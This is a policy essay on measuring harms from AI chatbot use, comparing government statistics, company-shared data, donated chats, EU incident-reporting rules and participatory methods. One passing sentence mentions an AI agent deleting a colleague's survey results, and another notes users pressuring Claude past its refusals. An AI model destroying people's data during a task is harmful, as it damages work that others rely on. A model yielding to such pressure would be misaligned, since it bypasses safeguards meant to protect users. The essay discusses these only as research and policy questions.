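National statistical offices can keep definitions stable for decades, and some can compel businesses to answer. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) points to Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017, which lets the Office for National Statistics run mandatory surveys of businesses. The office also receives aggregated data from payment companies, and the paper suggests a similar arrangement for AI.

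They list figures that governments could ask for, including the number of users, use by region, and use by industry under the standard codes that agencies already apply to businesses. The list also includes the intended purpose of users' requests, such as CV screening, therapy or medical questions.

These figures would be most useful if linked to other records. Stein and colleagues give the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which combines population-wide data on a drug's effects with observations from individual doctors, and can then require a new warning or withdraw the drug. An agency that knew how many people in each region used chatbots for therapy could compare this with changes in hospital admissions. The comparison could help estimate the probability of harm, which usage shares alone don't provide, though it wouldn't prove that chatbots caused the changes.

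Official statistics, though, are slower and less detailed than chat data. Anthropic describes government statistics as "more coarse-grained" than its own estimates of productivity, a comparison that favors the company but is fair. Government statistics also lag behind new kinds of work, as O\*NET does. An industry code would probably put an AI companion service under software or information services, along with thousands of unrelated businesses.

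There are also practical obstacles. Companies may object that figures by industry would show competitors where demand is growing. People may dislike a government collecting data about their therapy chats, even if it collects only totals. When people run openly available models on their own computers, no company has records for an agency to request.

Agencies are therefore better suited to maintaining a small set of stable categories than to spotting a new harm, such as distress when a company retires a chatbot.

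### Outside researchers with a company's data

In 2026, Anthropic tried letting outsiders choose the questions. Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab, the University of Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, each wrote their own. Anthropic ran the questions through Anthropic Insights, and the researchers received categories and counts but no conversations.

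| Group | Subject | Sample, April–May 2026 | Clusters Anthropic redacted or removed | Conversations affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | How people and AI share work | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | How people feel while using Claude | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | 3.33%, plus one entire question | 3.85% |
| METR | Time saved by coding agents | About 250,000 Claude Code conversations | 1.8% | 2.96% |

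Anthropic could review the work on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. The contracts explicitly allowed the researchers to publish inconvenient findings. Anthropic says the corrections it requested concerned descriptions of its method.

*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale*, the Stanford paper, describes the removed conversations simply as violations of Anthropic's usage policies. Anthropic says it shared most categories of misuse and withheld only those showing how users got around its safeguards. If Anthropic is right, the released data are more useful for studying misuse than the Stanford paper suggests. One published category does describe people using urgency, emotional pressure or claims of authority to push past Claude's refusals.

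The researchers were not fully independent. Anthropic chose groups it already knew and trusted, reviewed their proposals for legal risk, paid for the analysis, and made the final decision on which data to share. But it explained each redaction to the researchers and published the same outputs they received, so the omissions are much easier to judge than those in an ordinary company report.

### What the outsiders asked

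Anthropic acknowledges that its partners pursued research it wouldn't have thought to design. The Stanford team, for example, asked how much was at stake in each task. A classifier rated each task on whether anyone could undo a mistake, who would see the result, and how much damage an error could cause. It labeled 44% of tasks "consequential" and 12% "high stakes". High-stakes tasks made up about 24% of legal and financial guidance.

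Of the Claude conversations with a task to rate, 56% involved consequential tasks. Since 34% of all conversations had no task to rate, the share of all conversations is about 0.66 × 56%, or 37%, rather than the "over half" in Anthropic's post. That is still a large share, and someone worried about serious mistakes could not have learned it from a list of topics or occupations.

The stakes labels also revealed a possible weakness in human oversight. Users substantially reworked Claude's output in 46% of the least important tasks and 60% of consequential ones, but only 52% of high-stakes ones. In high-stakes conversations, they more often asked Claude to explain its output. They may have been checking it carefully before relying on it, or felt less able to challenge it.

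The researchers' definitions also produced a much lower estimate of delegation. Anthropic had classified 45% of Claude.ai conversations as automation in November 2025. The Stanford team used a scale that runs from AI acting alone to complete human control, and found that AI worked alone or with minimal human input in only 18.2%, while the human led in 72%. The samples are about six months apart, but much of the difference probably comes from the definitions. Anthropic counts it as automation when someone sends one clear instruction and takes the result, but that person could count as leading on a scale based on who directs the work.

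Outsiders' labels need checking as much as a company's do. The Stanford team tested each question on ten WildChat conversations, where Claude's labels initially matched the researchers' 56% of the time. The team then reworded the questions until every label matched on those same conversations. A classifier that is wrong 20% of the time would label all ten correctly by luck about one time in nine, and repeated rewording makes a perfect score even more likely. The paper's percentages are best read as rough estimates until someone tests the labels on new conversations.

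The other two projects have produced only early results. The Oxford team found that warmth from Claude was associated with more positive feelings in users, and refusals or disagreement with users pushing back. METR's preliminary results suggest that newer models save more time than older ones. As of 2 December 2026, Anthropic's post still described both write-ups as unfinished.

None of the three projects was designed to measure fraud, political influence or long-term dependence. More groups would widen the range of questions, but Anthropic found the pilot slow and resource-intensive, and hasn't decided how far to expand it.

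### Donated chats

Data donation lets researchers study conversations without a company's permission. They can also choose their own classifier and, if participants agree, read the text and follow the same person for years. In Anthropic's pilot studies, the researchers did not know who the participants were, had a few weeks of data, and could not link one person's conversations.

*AI-Wrapped* (Fang, Karny and colleagues, 2026) collected 48,495 conversations from 82 US adults who had used ChatGPT or Claude in 2025. Participants exported their histories, deleted anything they didn't want to share, and received a playful report on their habits in return. Some still worried that people would judge them. Donation doesn't need a company's consent, but it does depend on the company's export tools, and Fang and colleagues describe exporting data as ranging "from cumbersome to impossible". Researchers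 are in a stronger position where the law gives people a right to their data, as in the European study of 300 ChatGPT users.

Independent researchers' choice of categories can also produce alarming figures. The study flagged 73.2% of participants for over-reliance on AI. But its method gave every participant three "red flags", whether or not their chats contained three problems, and the model was instructed to be "slightly ruthless". The 73.2% is therefore not an estimate of how many people rely on AI too much.

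Sample size also matters. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of emotional reliance. At that rate, a group of 82 people would usually include no such users, and the four-country study of 1,252 participants would include about two. The Rutgers panel of 65,689 adults would include about 99, enough to begin studying what their conversations have in common. A large panel is expensive to maintain, and people with something to hide may not join, but it offers the best chance of tracking a slow harm without relying on a company's categories.

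### Regulators

OpenAI's return to the subject of manipulation suggests that a legal requirement can keep a category on a company's list when the company would rather drop it. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules of this kind. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises four duties for providers of the most advanced general-purpose models: evaluate the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. None of these requires providers to publish usage statistics. Companies can meet the duties by following a voluntary code of practice, which has applied since 2 August 2025, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

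The code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* also requires signatories to look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Its examples include public mental health, the environment and concentration of power. The last two were missing from the categories that Rowe and colleagues derived from Reddit posts, so a legal list can include harms that people rarely complain about online.

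Before releasing a model, a signatory must send a report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these companies. The report must describe how the model "has been used and is expected to be used". But the code doesn't prescribe usage categories, so one company could send detailed statistics and another a few paragraphs. Signatories publish a summary only if doing so helps to assess or reduce systemic risks. They must give independent evaluators access to their models, but the code doesn't require them to share usage logs with those evaluators.

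The rules on incidents are more specific. A company must send an initial report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to someone's health, including mental health, or to fundamental rights, property or the environment. A reasonable suspicion that the model led to the harm is enough to require a report. The report must name the harm, the victim or affected group, and the chain of events. The Commission has published a standard form, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

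These rules should make companies count cyberattacks, deaths and other severe events more consistently. They work less well for harm spread thinly over many people. If a million users each lose a little sleep or see their friends less often, perhaps no single case is serious enough to report. Public mental health is one of the code's examples of systemic risk, but a company could still leave emotional reliance off its list. This is because a systemic risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, and people have also become attached to much simpler companion apps.

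The code doesn't cover the developers of such apps unless they also provide one of the most advanced models. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these obligations. Such a narrow scope may be sensible for catastrophic risks, but it makes the code a poor basis for a general taxonomy of harm.

The reporting deadlines also begin only when a company learns that its model was involved. If the nurse's patient died after a wrong dose, the hospital might investigate the death without finding the chat. A company that searched less for such cases would also have fewer to report. To reduce this problem, the code calls for signatories to check police and media reports, social media and incident databases, and to make it easy for users and others to report harm.

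### People who use AI or live with its effects

People who have experienced a harm may describe it in terms that a taxonomy's designer wouldn't think of. A gamebook writer interviewed by Anthropic said there was "only the illusion of collaboration" in storytelling sessions with AI, because the AI rarely seemed to drive the creative decisions. A classifier could easily label the same sessions as collaborative.

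*ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2025) offers a more structured method for finding possible harms before anyone builds a system. In ECHO's first trial, 251 students read short scenarios about biased AI in medical diagnosis or hiring. For each scenario, they considered a particular party, such as a patient, a job applicant, a developer or a hospital, and then chose up to two harms from a list based on Shelby's taxonomy.

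Some of the students' answers would be easy to miss in a list of technical errors. When the scenario involved using a diagnostic system in a way its designers hadn't intended, students chose damage to health and well-being in 47% of responses about patients and alienation in 42%. They also identified harms to developers, including stress and extra work.

The trial produced maps that designers and auditors could use to discuss risks early, but it did not revise the taxonomy or change a product. The statistical support for its results is also modest. The chosen harms differed between types of bias at the usual 5% significance level in only one of the eight combinations of setting and affected party. Tantalaki and colleagues used a looser 10% level and call the results exploratory.

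The more basic problem is that most participants were young students of science or technology who imagined being patients or applicants. They also couldn't add categories of harm, only influence how often each existing one appeared. The researchers had already removed harms to society as a whole because these are hard to trace to particular design decisions.

Starting with people's descriptions gives them more influence over the categories. The Reddit study found grief over discontinued AI companions this way, though nobody in it was asked to take part. A designer could combine the two approaches by asking patients or former companion users to describe what went wrong, drafting categories from their answers, and asking them what the draft misses.

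Such methods still won't reach everyone. The colleague whose survey results an AI agent deleted may have no account with the company and no feedback button. To find harms that the victims don't know about, investigators also need records from employers, hospitals and other organisations that use AI.

### Comparing the proposals

Four changes could give outsiders more influence over the categories: published codebooks, a shared core of categories with local additions, a right for outsiders to pose questions, and scheduled revision. The table shows how they would apply to three gaps in existing schemes.

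| Gap | Published codebook | Shared core with local additions | Right to pose questions | Scheduled revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erotic writing that may be counted as fiction | Shows where it belongs, but not how much there is | Gives a figure if the core includes it | One question could give an estimate | Helps if someone raises the issue |
| Religious use in Nigeria and Pakistan | Shows that no category exists | A local category would count it | A local researcher could ask | Could add it at the next review |
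| Grief over a retired chatbot | Shows that no category exists | Probably too new for the core | Helps once someone thinks to ask | Could add it after the first cases |

A codebook would give the definition of every category, the classifier's instructions, the exclusions and the results of human checks. Publishing one takes little work, and OpenAI's published definitions have already made the four-country comparison possible. Companies may have to keep some clustering settings secret, but that doesn't justify withholding the definition of "practical guidance" or "fiction". However, publishing a codebook doesn't require a company to count anything new.

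A shared core of categories would let readers compare companies. Incident reporting is closer to having one than usage reporting is. In draft guidance on incidents involving high-risk AI systems, the European Commission (2025) aims to match the common reporting framework of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, wherever possible. A core for usage could begin with categories that people label consistently, such as work, coursework and personal use, and add yes-or-no questions on health, legal problems and a few serious harms. A statistical agency could maintain it, and local researchers could add categories for their own countries. The main danger is that companies would treat the core as the complete list, so each report should also describe what its residual category contains.

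Giving outsiders a right to ask questions would do the most to reveal missing categories, because they wouldn't have to persuade a company that a subject was worth counting. The EU's Digital Services Act, which Balayn and colleagues cite, already requires online platforms to provide access to data. Anthropic's pilot suggests that access to AI usage data is feasible too, but the pilot's partners took part by invitation.

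Computing costs are a small obstacle. At Clio's 2024 prices, one run on 250,000 conversations would cost about $120, so even a separate run for each of the Stanford team's 17 questions would cost about $2,100 in total. Staff time for privacy and legal review is probably the larger cost. Questions with fixed answers should need less review because they produce only counts, whereas Anthropic's staff had to read and sometimes redact the descriptions of open-ended clusters. An independent panel could choose a set number of these questions each year, and the company would have to publish a reason for refusing any of them.

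Scheduled revision would stop a scheme from going out of date unnoticed. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code recommended reviewing it regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates only in rare cases. Two years is too long for usage categories, even if it suits a legal code, because a harm such as the grief over GPT-4o can appear and peak twice in that time. A yearly review would be better, with a quicker way to add harms that clinicians or users report.

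Frequent revision makes trends harder to follow. Anthropic added a new classifier and changed other methods in its June 2026 report, and even sensible improvements can make new figures incomparable with earlier ones. Companies can reduce this problem by labelling one sample under both the old and new schemes each time they make a change. If the share of health conversations rises from 5% to 8% in the same sample, readers will know that the extra three percentage points come from the new definition.
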